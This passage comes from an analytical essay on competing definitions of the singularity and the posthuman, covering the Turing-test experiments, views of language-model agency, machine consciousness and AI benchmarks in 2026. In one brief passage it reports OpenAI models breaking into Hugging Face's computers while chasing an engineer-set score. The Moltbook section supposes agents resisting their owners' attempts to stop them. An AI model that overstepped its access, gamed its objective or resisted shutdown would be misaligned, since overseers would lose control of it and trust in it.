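*The King of Weird Futures*, a review in Utopia or Dystopia, doubts that leaving the human system (Roden's "Wide Human") matters as much as Roden thinks. Humans and their technology have always changed together, so whatever comes next could be a continuation of that process. Isolation produced new species on the Galápagos, but technology now develops quickly, continuously and worldwide. The reviewer therefore expects the most radical changes to come from inside the Wide Human, which has the resources to spread them.

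That may well be right as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the definition, because Roden never says that disconnected beings must be very different from us. It does show a drawback of the definition, though. If people altered themselves beyond recognition and went on running their power stations, Roden would have to call them human.

The thesis also seems too broad. Suppose a bacterium escapes from a laboratory and thrives in the soil only because of a gene that engineers gave it. It would appear to meet every condition, since people made it, a technical alteration let it leave the human system, and it maintains itself. Yet hardly anyone would call it posthuman. Roden could require more functional autonomy, but he would then have to say how much, and he deliberately requires little to avoid assuming that posthumans must resemble us.

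A smaller problem with the 2013 wording is that a robot descended from a feral lineage stays posthuman by inheritance, even if it starts working in a human factory and relies on human mechanics. The 2018 wording seems to correct this by requiring that a posthuman "now acts outside" the Wide Human.

The Notre Dame reviewer raises a different worry, that Roden says too little about how an agent differs from a moral agent. Something might maintain itself very well and have no moral motives or emotions. This doesn't refute the definition, but it is important to anyone who hopes that posthumans would belong to the same moral community as people.

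Roden himself made the most damaging concession in 2018, when he wrote that the thesis has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs. He thought a hyperplastic agent might be something that no human could recognise as an agent, and he suspected that even the boundary of the Wide Human was another way of putting ourselves at the centre. The thesis cannot work as a test for such exotic cases. It is more useful for ordinary machines, because investigators can find out who repairs a machine and who pays for its electricity, though whether the machine has disconnected will often be a matter of degree.

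### Critical posthumanism

Critical posthumanists question humanism rather than predict successors to humanity. Stefan Herbrechter, one of the school's main theorists, distinguishes "posthuman-ism", which is talk about a figure called the posthuman, from "post-humanism", which is thought that comes after humanism. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, he is interested in the second. He criticizes the belief that humans are exceptional, different in their very being from animals and technical objects. He doesn't dispute humanism's cultural, moral and scientific achievements, and he thinks humans still have a special responsibility for the planet.

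The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles put the title of her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) in the past tense. According to Herbrechter, she did so partly to show that the wish to surpass the human was already present at the start of cybernetics, the twentieth-century study of feedback and control in machines and living things. He traces the wish much further back, to religion and art, so in the sense of wanting to be more than human, people have always been posthuman.

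The philosopher Rosi Braidotti gives "posthuman" a political meaning. Her book *The Posthuman* moves beyond the self, the species and death in successive chapters. Herbrechter reads her as speaking for those whom the humanist idea of "man" left out. In this sense, people who were never considered fully human may already be posthuman, without any technology. Herbrechter himself treats posthumans as figures that express what people want and fear, like the monsters and cyborgs of fiction.

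Roden and the critical posthumanists agree that people and technology are inseparable, but they disagree about when the posthuman begins. Roden argues that being human consists of this entanglement with technology, so the posthuman begins only where the entanglement ends. The critical posthumanists think it discredits the old picture of a self-contained human, so they already call people posthuman. Bostrom notes in his 2008 paper that Hayles's concept of the posthuman is completely different from his.

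Critical posthumanism applies the word "posthuman" to everyone at all times, so it cannot tell us whether the AI of 2026 marks a transition. This is a defect only if one wants a forecast. Critical posthumanists do warn forecasters that they often assume they know what the "human" in "posthuman" is. Herbrechter also acknowledges that posthumanists and transhumanists together have made a conceptual mess, and that posthumanist theorists often fail to see how they supply ideas to the technology companies they criticise.

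### Four cases

Suppose a woman has a brain implant that gives her a far better memory than anyone else's. Suppose also that a man's mind runs as software in a commercial data centre, that a superintelligence does exactly what people ask of it and nothing more, and that solar-powered robots about as clever as ants mine materials and repair and copy themselves in a remote desert without human help.

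| Case | Bostrom's posthuman being | Bostrom's posthuman condition | Roden's disconnection | Critical posthumanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the implant | Yes | No, she is one person | No | As posthuman as everyone else |
| Uploaded mind | Yes, if it need not age | Only if uploads become numerous | No, while people run the hardware | No, the idea misunderstands minds |
| Obedient superintelligence | Yes, if a program can be a being | Depends on what people do with it | No | No, it leaves humans as masters |
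| Machine lineage | Probably not | No, unless the robots count as people | Yes | Not what the word is for |

Whether Bostrom would call the woman posthuman depends on what her implant does. If it restored lost speech, or improved her memory only to a memory champion's level, she would still be within the human range. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, describes the transhuman as an intermediate form, with traits that exceed human capacities but are not yet posthuman. Roden would not call her posthuman however good her memory became, because she would still need surgeons, electricity and other people's language. Herbrechter considers it facile to think that people become posthuman by becoming cyborgs.

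To upload a mind, technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and run the result on a computer. Bostrom thinks that uploading would almost certainly bring about a posthuman condition, since uploads could copy themselves in minutes, live indefinitely and control everything they sensed. In Roden's terms, a single upload would be a wide human descendant but not yet posthuman, because it would stay inside the Wide Human for as long as technicians replaced its disks. Critical posthumanists often scoff at uploading, according to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, because it assumes Descartes's picture of a unified self that stands apart from the world. According to an essay in Electronic Book Review, Hayles likewise warned that treating information as if it needed no body revives that picture, so on this view an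 upload would be the purest form of the old humanist self.

Bostrom and Roden disagree most sharply about the obedient superintelligence and the desert robots. Bostrom's definition is based on ability, so the superintelligence counts as posthuman and the robots don't. (The robots might run for a thousand years, but it is hard to say what healthspan means for something with so little mind.) Roden's is based on independence and gives the reverse result. A superintelligence with no purposes except the ones people set is part of the Wide Human, just as a toothbrush is. Roden thinks that beings less capable than humans are unlikely to disconnect, though he doesn't rule it out, and the example stipulates that these robots have. A critical posthumanist would probably see the perfect servant as a humanist fantasy and the robots as a familiar figure from science fiction.

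Greater intelligence alone cannot make a machine posthuman on Roden's account, nor can independence alone on Bostrom's. Anyone who claims that a machine is posthuman is relying on one of these standards, and evidence that the machine meets it is not evidence that it meets the other.

### Posthumans without a singularity, and a singularity without posthumans

Bostrom charts two paths of technological development from the human condition to a posthuman one. One rises gradually and the other abruptly. Only the abrupt path represents what he calls the singularity hypothesis.

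Medicine alone could gradually make a society posthuman. If the yearly risk of death is a constant *h* throughout life, the average lifespan is about 1/*h* years. Bostrom estimates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years, which implies a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. His threshold of 500 years implies a risk of 1 in 500. Suppose that doctors took three centuries to bring the risk down to that level at every age, while computers became no more intelligent. Statisticians usually calculate life expectancy from the current year's death rates, so the figure could pass 500 while the oldest person alive was still under 150. The society would then be in a posthuman condition, and its members would have a posthuman healthspan. But neither Vinge nor Good would call this a singularity, because no superhuman mind would have appeared and progress would not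 have accelerated.

Roden also allows that posthumans could emerge slowly. Over many generations, people might alter their descendants' brains until some of them no longer thought in anything like sentences. These descendants could drift out of human society as a new species separates from an old one, though a few might keep a vestigial ability to talk with the rest of us. Speculative posthumanism is therefore a weaker claim than the singularity hypothesis, since it doesn't require machines or minds that improve themselves. Biological change wouldn't necessarily be slow, however, because Vinge counted improvements to the human brain among his routes to a singularity.

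A singularity in Jack Clark's sense could also leave human nature unchanged. AI could advance science faster than people could follow, yet people might notice little beyond cheaper energy and better materials, and they might think, age and die much as they do now. If the AI stayed obedient to people and dependent on them, nothing would have disconnected in Roden's sense either.

Bostrom's usage doesn't quite permit this combination, because he defines the singularity hypothesis in terms of an abrupt passage into a posthuman condition. But that passage need not alter anyone's body or brain. If removable headsets gave most people near-complete control over what they saw and heard after a decade of extremely rapid technical growth, the change would meet his definitions of both a singularity and a posthuman condition.

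## Whether conversation, a human form or consciousness is enough

Definitions of the singularity focus on intelligence and the pace of change, and most definitions of the posthuman focus on ability or independence. But people often judge machines by more familiar signs, such as fluent conversation, a human form or apparent consciousness. Of these, conversation has been used as a test the longest.

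### Turing's game and the ELIZA effect

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that "Can machines think?" is too vague a question to answer directly, and he proposed a game instead. An interrogator in a separate room sends typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to cause a mistake, for example by describing a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

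Typing hides the voice and the body, so the interrogator can judge only the words. The standard is relative, since the machine has to mislead people about as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. Most later researchers have used a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to identify the person. Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

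A much simpler program than Turing had in mind can impress people. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, which looked for patterns in a user's sentence and rearranged the words into a reply, usually in the manner of a psychotherapist. Such a program can respond to a statement that someone is unhappy by asking why, with no information about unhappiness. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Ten years later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

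The tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a program because of its replies is now called the ELIZA effect. A well-known possible case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's language model LaMDA in 2022. LaMDA's replies described it as sentient and expressed a wish to be recognized as a person, and Lemoine took this as a sign that it was sentient or nearly so (Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, *ChatGPT*, 2023). LaMDA was far more capable than ELIZA, so comparing the two doesn't prove him wrong. But a model trained on human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

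### The San Diego experiments

The best current evidence on Turing's game comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. Their paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported two experiments, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work with a third in May 2026. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the program as the person half the time.

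The first experiment used 126 undergraduates and the second used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Both allowed five minutes of conversation, while the third, with 205 new participants, allowed fifteen. According to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers wrote two sets of instructions for the language models. One told the model only that it was in a Turing test. The other gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang.

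| System | Instructions | Length of chat | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
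| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 15 minutes | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 outperformed the people it competed against, whom interrogators judged to be human only 27 per cent of the time. LLaMa's 56 per cent was too close to half to distinguish from guessing, which still counts as a pass. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast about 25 years late, since interrogators correctly identified the human only 64 per cent of the time.

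The most informative result in the table is that a paragraph of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success, although the model had the same weights and abilities in both conditions. A measure of intelligence should not depend so heavily on instructions. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and summarise legal documents and ELIZA can do neither. GPT-5, the newest of the models, scored lower than GPT-4.5, though the longer chats and different participants make that comparison uncertain.

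The persona mostly supplied imperfections. Interrogators tended to take small typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informal directness as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, since people had to write the persona for them.

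### What passing the test shows

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He says that what it takes to convince people keeps changing, and that text on a screen gives a very narrow view of what intelligence involves.

The result depends heavily on the judges, as Seth says, but gullibility alone can't explain it. A judge who believed everything would find both partners equally convincing and have to guess, so the program would score 50 per cent. For it to reach 73 per cent, the judges must have had a mistaken idea of how people write, and the program must have matched that idea better than the people did. The judges were also good at rejecting ELIZA, and those given fifteen minutes rejected it more often. San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants,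 perhaps because they could ask one another about the campus.

A harder version of the game could be much better evidence. If expert interrogators had several days and could ask for original proofs, working software and help with an unfamiliar problem, a machine would need broad ability to pass. But the proofs and software would then be the evidence, so the judges could drop the requirement to seem human. That requirement might even hide an exceptional machine's ability, because the judges could tell it wasn't human if it answered too well.

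Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral that "singularity" often refers to AI improving itself so quickly that technological progress becomes hard to predict, understand or control. He said a model "can be convincing in conversation" without being able to drive improvements in its own intelligence, so the Turing test is not a useful measure of how close the singularity is.

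Conversely, a program could design better AI systems without being able to hold a conversation. The same training lets today's language models converse and write code, so fluent conversation is reasonable indirect evidence that a model can do AI research. Testing the model on AI research tasks gives more direct evidence.

Programs that pass as human could create a serious impersonation problem for a society even if technology kept advancing at its usual pace. Jones says that people who meet strangers online should now be much less confident that they are talking to a person, and Bergen worries about programs that persuade people to hand over their Social Security numbers or vote for a party.

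### Libraries that talk

Language models may converse fluently without having minds. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a good into one number, and a language model does something similar for text. On this view, it is a mistake to ask when the model will become a superintelligent agent, and more useful to ask the questions people had to face after the invention of print, such as who benefits and what institutions would keep the information reliable.

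Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar position by asking what an agent is. They take three conditions for autonomous agency from theories that tie the mind to a living body. An agent must be a product of its own activity, as an animal is when it feeds itself and heals. It must generate its own norms or goals, and it must start and sustain its own interactions with its surroundings. They call ChatGPT "a library-that-talks" and conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

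The comparison with libraries and markets is hardest to defend for agents in the engineers' sense. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, and no printing press has done anything like that. Defenders can answer that bureaucracies and markets also do things that nobody in them intended, and that the models were pursuing a score that engineers had set. This is a good answer to people who see the break-in as proof of a mind, but it offers little reassurance about what such a technology might do.

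Models probably do more than pass on what people have already written. Training with automatic checkers can reward solutions that nobody has written down. In August, OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. TechCentral reports that an internal model generated the results and that the proof-checking program Lean verified them. The model may have recombined inherited methods, as human mathematicians also do.

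Even if Farrell and his co-authors are right about what models are, some kinds of singularity would not be ruled out. Von Neumann's version requires no superhuman mind, so a cultural technology could presumably bring it about. The argument conflicts much more with Good's and Vinge's versions, which do require one. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn that people who dismiss models as mere statistics tend to assume the risks will disappear once users stop being fooled, and so overlook what the systems can really do.

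### Posthumanists disagree about chatbots

The linguist Emily Bender is the best-known defender of a sharp distinction between human and machine language. She separates linguistic form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links that form to what a speaker intends to communicate about the world. Language models learn from form alone, so in her view they have no access to meaning, and readers supply it by imagining a mind behind the text. She and her colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots". She also fears that people who equate minds with machines will see other people as less than fully human.

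Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, object that Bender's argument treats humans as self-contained subjects and technologies as passive tools. They find an early version of this argument in Plato, who complained that written words seem intelligent but always give the same answer when a reader questions them. To counter this tradition, they cite the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that people became human only by using technologies, including writing. They also cite N. Katherine Hayles, who argues that the phrase "stochastic parrot" assumes that only human cognition counts. She points out that parrots think, and she credits language models with a non-human kind of cognition that researchers should study on its own terms.

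Celis Bueno and Markelj propose "machinic agency" as an alternative, a term they draw from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In their view, the ability to act arises from the connections among many parts, including developers, moderators, users, data, servers, electricity and cooling water, rather than belonging to the user or the model. They are not claiming that ChatGPT is sentient. They think believers in a singularity picture machine agency as a superior version of our own, and so make the same human-centred mistake as Bender.

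That criticism applies to many popular accounts, but not really to Good's argument, which requires only that a machine be better than people at designing machines. Machinic agency also has the practical drawback that, if the ability to act is spread over the whole network, it is harder to tell when one part has taken over work that people used to do. Anyone looking for self-improving AI needs to know when that happens.

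In *Humanism strikes back?*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) raise a related worry from within posthumanism, that their colleagues have welcomed AI too eagerly because they like how it unsettles humanist ideas. They distinguish "technical self-development", in which technology develops without human supervision, from "post-dualist self-development", which doesn't set mind against matter or people against everything else. They argue that the technical kind is fundamentally different from the other ways in which matter can be said to act. On this view, an AI system revising itself differs in kind from a river changing its course, although both are unsupervised.

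On their account, blurring the line between people and machines is not enough to make generative AI a posthuman breakthrough. Companies build chatbots to imitate people, and users respond to the imitation, so the technology may strengthen the human-centred outlook that posthumanists oppose. A singularity could then be a triumph of humanism, with machines improving themselves at extraordinary speed to extend human mastery. Their distinction doesn't prove that this will happen, but it separates two possible meanings of "self-development", and only the technical one bears on the arguments of Good and Vinge.

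In the undated blog post *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim*, Carrigan worries that posthumanist theory may help those who want courts to recognise language models as persons. He looks to the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati's humanism, which is based on relationships, rather than one that defines people by their individual abilities, because machines keep reproducing those abilities and the definition would have to keep shrinking.

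### People who think with machines

The posthuman may be the person using the computer. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook, much as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts it without checking. Andy Clark later called humans "natural-born cyborgs", and in 2025 he extended the argument to generative AI.

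Coeckelbergh and Gunkel describe how a text-generating program might change the way people write. Someone who used to think while composing sentences now thinks about which prompt to give, compares several drafts and begins to experience writing differently. They regard the person, the language and the program as co-authors, and add that people never had full control over language. Barandiaran and Almendros say that pairing a person with such a program can produce "midtended" agency, in which the machine helps form an intention as well as carry it out. An ordinary tool, such as a hammer, helps people do what they have already decided to do.

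A chatbot doesn't fit Otto's case very well. His notebook contains what he wrote in it, and he can trust it completely. A careful user has reason to check a chatbot's answers, and the company that runs it can replace the model overnight. So by Clark and Chalmers's standards, many chatbot users have not yet made chatbots part of their minds, and those who trust them without checking come closest.

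Whether such users meet the definitions depends partly on where a mind ends. Suppose a mathematician works with a model so closely that together they reason far better than any unaided person. She may already be posthuman by Bostrom's standard if the model is part of her mind, but not if it is a tool. Roden would call her human either way, since both she and the model remain inside the human system. Hayles and other critical posthumanists would say that people were hybrids long before computers.

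Vinge's requirement that the person and the computer together be superhumanly intelligent is easier to test, because observers can compare the pair with the person alone and with the computer alone. If the computer does just as well without the person, it is misleading to credit the ability to a hybrid.

### What a humanlike body adds

A body lets a machine do physical work, which no conversational system can do by itself. A human shape has the narrower advantage of letting the machine use stairs, door handles and factory workstations designed for people, so nobody has to rebuild the workplace. Wheels or a fixed arm are often better for a single task.

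In one of the longer trials, Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW car plant in South Carolina over about eleven months, their maker, the robotics company Figure, said in November 2025. These human-shaped machines did useful work, but people chose the job and maintained the robots, and a factory arm might have been able to do the same job. In October 2025, the company 1X put a home robot called NEO on sale for $20,000. When NEO can't do a chore, an employee wearing a headset can see through its cameras and guide it remotely, so a visitor might mistake the employee's intelligence for the robot's.

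People have confused appearance with ability for as long as robots have existed. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel note that researchers on human-robot interaction have always distinguished what a robot is, a machine, from what it appears to be, such as a baby seal or a companion. The ELIZA effect may well be stronger when the program has a face. But none of the definitions of the singularity mentions a human form, and Turing designed his test to hide the body. A human form also does not bring a robot closer to Roden's disconnection, because a humanoid depends on people for electricity and spare parts, as other robots do.

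A more serious argument that bodies matter came from critics of early AI, among them the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. They held that common sense comes from skilled physical activity and that following rules could not replace it. Language models have since managed jokes, translation and open conversation without bodies, which weakens the argument considerably. Engineers are now training similar models on images and movement to control robots. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to judge how well this works. If it succeeds, robots will be able to do far more kinds of work, whatever their shape, which will affect how much of the economy AI can change.

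### Moltbook

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment and humans are only supposed to watch. Agents soon produced posts about their own consciousness, complaints about their owners and a mock religion. Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity. The site looked like a machine society with its own culture. If it were one, it would be a much better candidate for Roden's disconnection than any chatbot.

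The security company Wiz found the site's database open to outsiders. It listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents for each owner. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person using a script, and owners could tell their agents what to write about. Readers therefore could not tell whether a striking post came from an owner's instruction, a person's joke or a model's own choice of words.

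Even the posts that models wrote without special instructions are weak evidence. The models had learned from a vast amount of human text, including internet forums and stories about machines that wake up, and they were likely to produce similar text on a discussion site full of AI agents. Programs in the San Diego experiments won by playing people, while the programs on Moltbook, and possibly some people there, were playing machines. In both cases the performance depended heavily on the role that the setting or the instructions assigned.

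The agents also relied on their owners for accounts, computing and electricity, so by Roden's standard the whole site was part of the human system. If agents had used the site to pool money, rent their own servers and keep running after their owners tried to stop them, that would have been more significant evidence, even if their posts were dull.

### Is consciousness a criterion?

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it has subjective experiences. None of the main definitions of the singularity requires a machine to be conscious. Good's requires superior performance at intellectual activities, Jack Clark's requires faster science, and von Neumann's doesn't mention minds. Rosman's concerns improvement and control. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, so his future contains conscious beings, but the growth he describes is technological.

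Vinge insisted on superhuman intelligence. He is the hardest case because he also described computers that are "awake" and networks that "wake up", which sounds as if he required consciousness too, but he put both expressions in quotation marks. If an unconscious machine did everything he expected of superhuman minds, it would be strange to say that his singularity had not occurred.

Definitions of the posthuman are a little more demanding. Bostrom's list of capacities includes enjoying life, which requires experiences, but a being might qualify by its reasoning alone. Roden sets no condition on an agent's inner life. Consciousness matters more in uploading, where people usually hope that a particular person will survive in the computer.

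Turing considered the objection that a machine can't think unless it feels. He replied that nobody can directly observe another person's feelings either, and that we politely assume other people think. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't believe anyone had to solve the mystery to answer his question. The same is true of the singularity, since researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up science without knowing whether the AI experiences anything.

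Evidence about machine consciousness is poor. Anthropic has found an internal workspace in Claude, which it calls J-space, that emerged during training without anyone designing it. The finding is relevant because, under one leading theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. According to TechCentral, Anthropic says J-space holds representations that the model can put into words, but cautions that it is not evidence of consciousness. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the idea of conscious machines is a tactic for selling AI products. Commercial motives are a reason to distrust announcements, but they can't show whether a machine has experiences.

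Consciousness could matter a great deal morally. If a system can suffer, how people treat it matters for the system's own sake, and copying the program could multiply the suffering thousands of times. Deleting a system that can't suffer wrongs nobody, except perhaps its users. Treating an unconscious system as conscious is also risky, because giving it legal protection might harm people's interests, and a company might use its model's supposed personhood to avoid responsibility.

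Coeckelbergh and Gunkel question the usual assumption that we must find out what an entity is before deciding how to treat it. They point out that humans have tended to decide in advance who belongs to the moral community. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that we can't leave social convention to settle whether something is sentient. People have often excluded others for bad reasons, which gives some support to the complaint about convention. But those exclusions were wrong largely because the people excluded could suffer, whatever the convention was, and that is a reason to want to know the facts about machines.

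Whether machines are conscious matters most if they replace people altogether. Bostrom has imagined a rich, technologically advanced future civilisation in which nobody is conscious. It could follow an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, and its machines could be posthuman in Roden's sense, but nobody would benefit from any of it.

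## Ability beyond the human range

Good and Vinge were interested in what a machine can do, whether or not it seems human. But people use "superhuman" to mean that a machine beats every person at one task, matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks (AGI), or far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them (superintelligence).

Machines have long been superhuman at single tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more accurately than anyone can. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Today's chess engines are much stronger, but they still only play chess, and making them stronger would not change that.

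Language models are harder to classify. The same model can translate dozens of languages, draft a contract and write a working program, and no person can do as many things as quickly. But it may fail at something any office worker does, such as remembering next month what a colleague explained today. Language models are therefore superhuman at many separate tasks but well short of superintelligence. Whether they count as AGI depends on which tasks the definition includes and how much weight it gives each one.

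### Faster minds and better minds

Speed is one way a mind could be far beyond human ability. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs very fast. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. For each day that passed for the captors, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape.

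"Strong superhumanity" would require a better mind as well as a faster one. Vinge admitted that he couldn't describe it precisely, but he suggested imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight, though rewiring the dog's mind first might change that. He thought most speculation about superintelligence described only the weak kind, in which the mind is faster but no better.

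Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The speed form is Vinge's weak superhumanity, and the quality form is close to his strong superhumanity. Bostrom argued that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

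AI companies can already run thousands of copies of a model, each of which writes faster than a person. Together, these copies come closest to a collective superintelligence. They are not a speed or quality superintelligence, because they lack some human abilities and would still lack them at a thousand times the speed.

Suppose one copy has a probability *p* of solving a problem, and *N* copies try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and 5,000 copies try, the chance is about 99.3 per cent. If *p* is zero, as it presumably is for Vinge's dog, extra copies don't help.

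The formula overestimates how well real copies would do, because they have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to find the few correct answers among thousands of wrong ones. In mathematics and programming an automatic checker can often do this, but no such checker exists for most questions in law or history. Many fast copies of a current model could therefore amount to a collective superintelligence in fields where answers are easy to check, but Bostrom's definition requires much more breadth.

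### Measuring generality

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to put these distinctions on a scale. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one at least the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The paper classed calculator software as not AI, the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging general AI.

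The scale has no fixed list of tasks, so two people could apply it to the same model and get different levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, provides a list. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. It has ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

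| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The separate scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, as one would expect of a model with fixed weights. Equal weighting can hide such a gap. A system that could learn nothing from its first year in a job could still score 90 per cent, though few employers would find it nearly as useful as a human colleague.

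The chosen theory may also leave out abilities that a machine lacks. Psychologists found the abilities it lists by studying how people differ, so an ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree would hardly appear in their data.

The score cannot detect superintelligence either, because its maximum is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already scored all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject.

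### Benchmarks in late 2026

Tests for AI systems also have ceilings, and models have recently reached several of them. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into simple game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text available to the model at each step. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the higher one better shows what a complete system can do, since customers also use models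 with other software. Neither score is evidence of ability beyond the human range, because a perfect score only matches what people can do. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems by September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Few mathematicians could solve problems from so many specialities, so the result shows unusual breadth, but the people who set the problems already knew the answers. Vinge made a similar point about the limits of tests in 1993, when he wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation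 could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

### The proofs of October and November

Solving problems that nobody has solved before is better evidence of ability beyond the human range. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results from an internal model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, could not read the paper without help from AI. OpenAI has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, according to Nautilus's *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026).

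The best-checked result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that makes every step of an argument explicit. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps against basic logical axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

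Volunteers took about a day to verify the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
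- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

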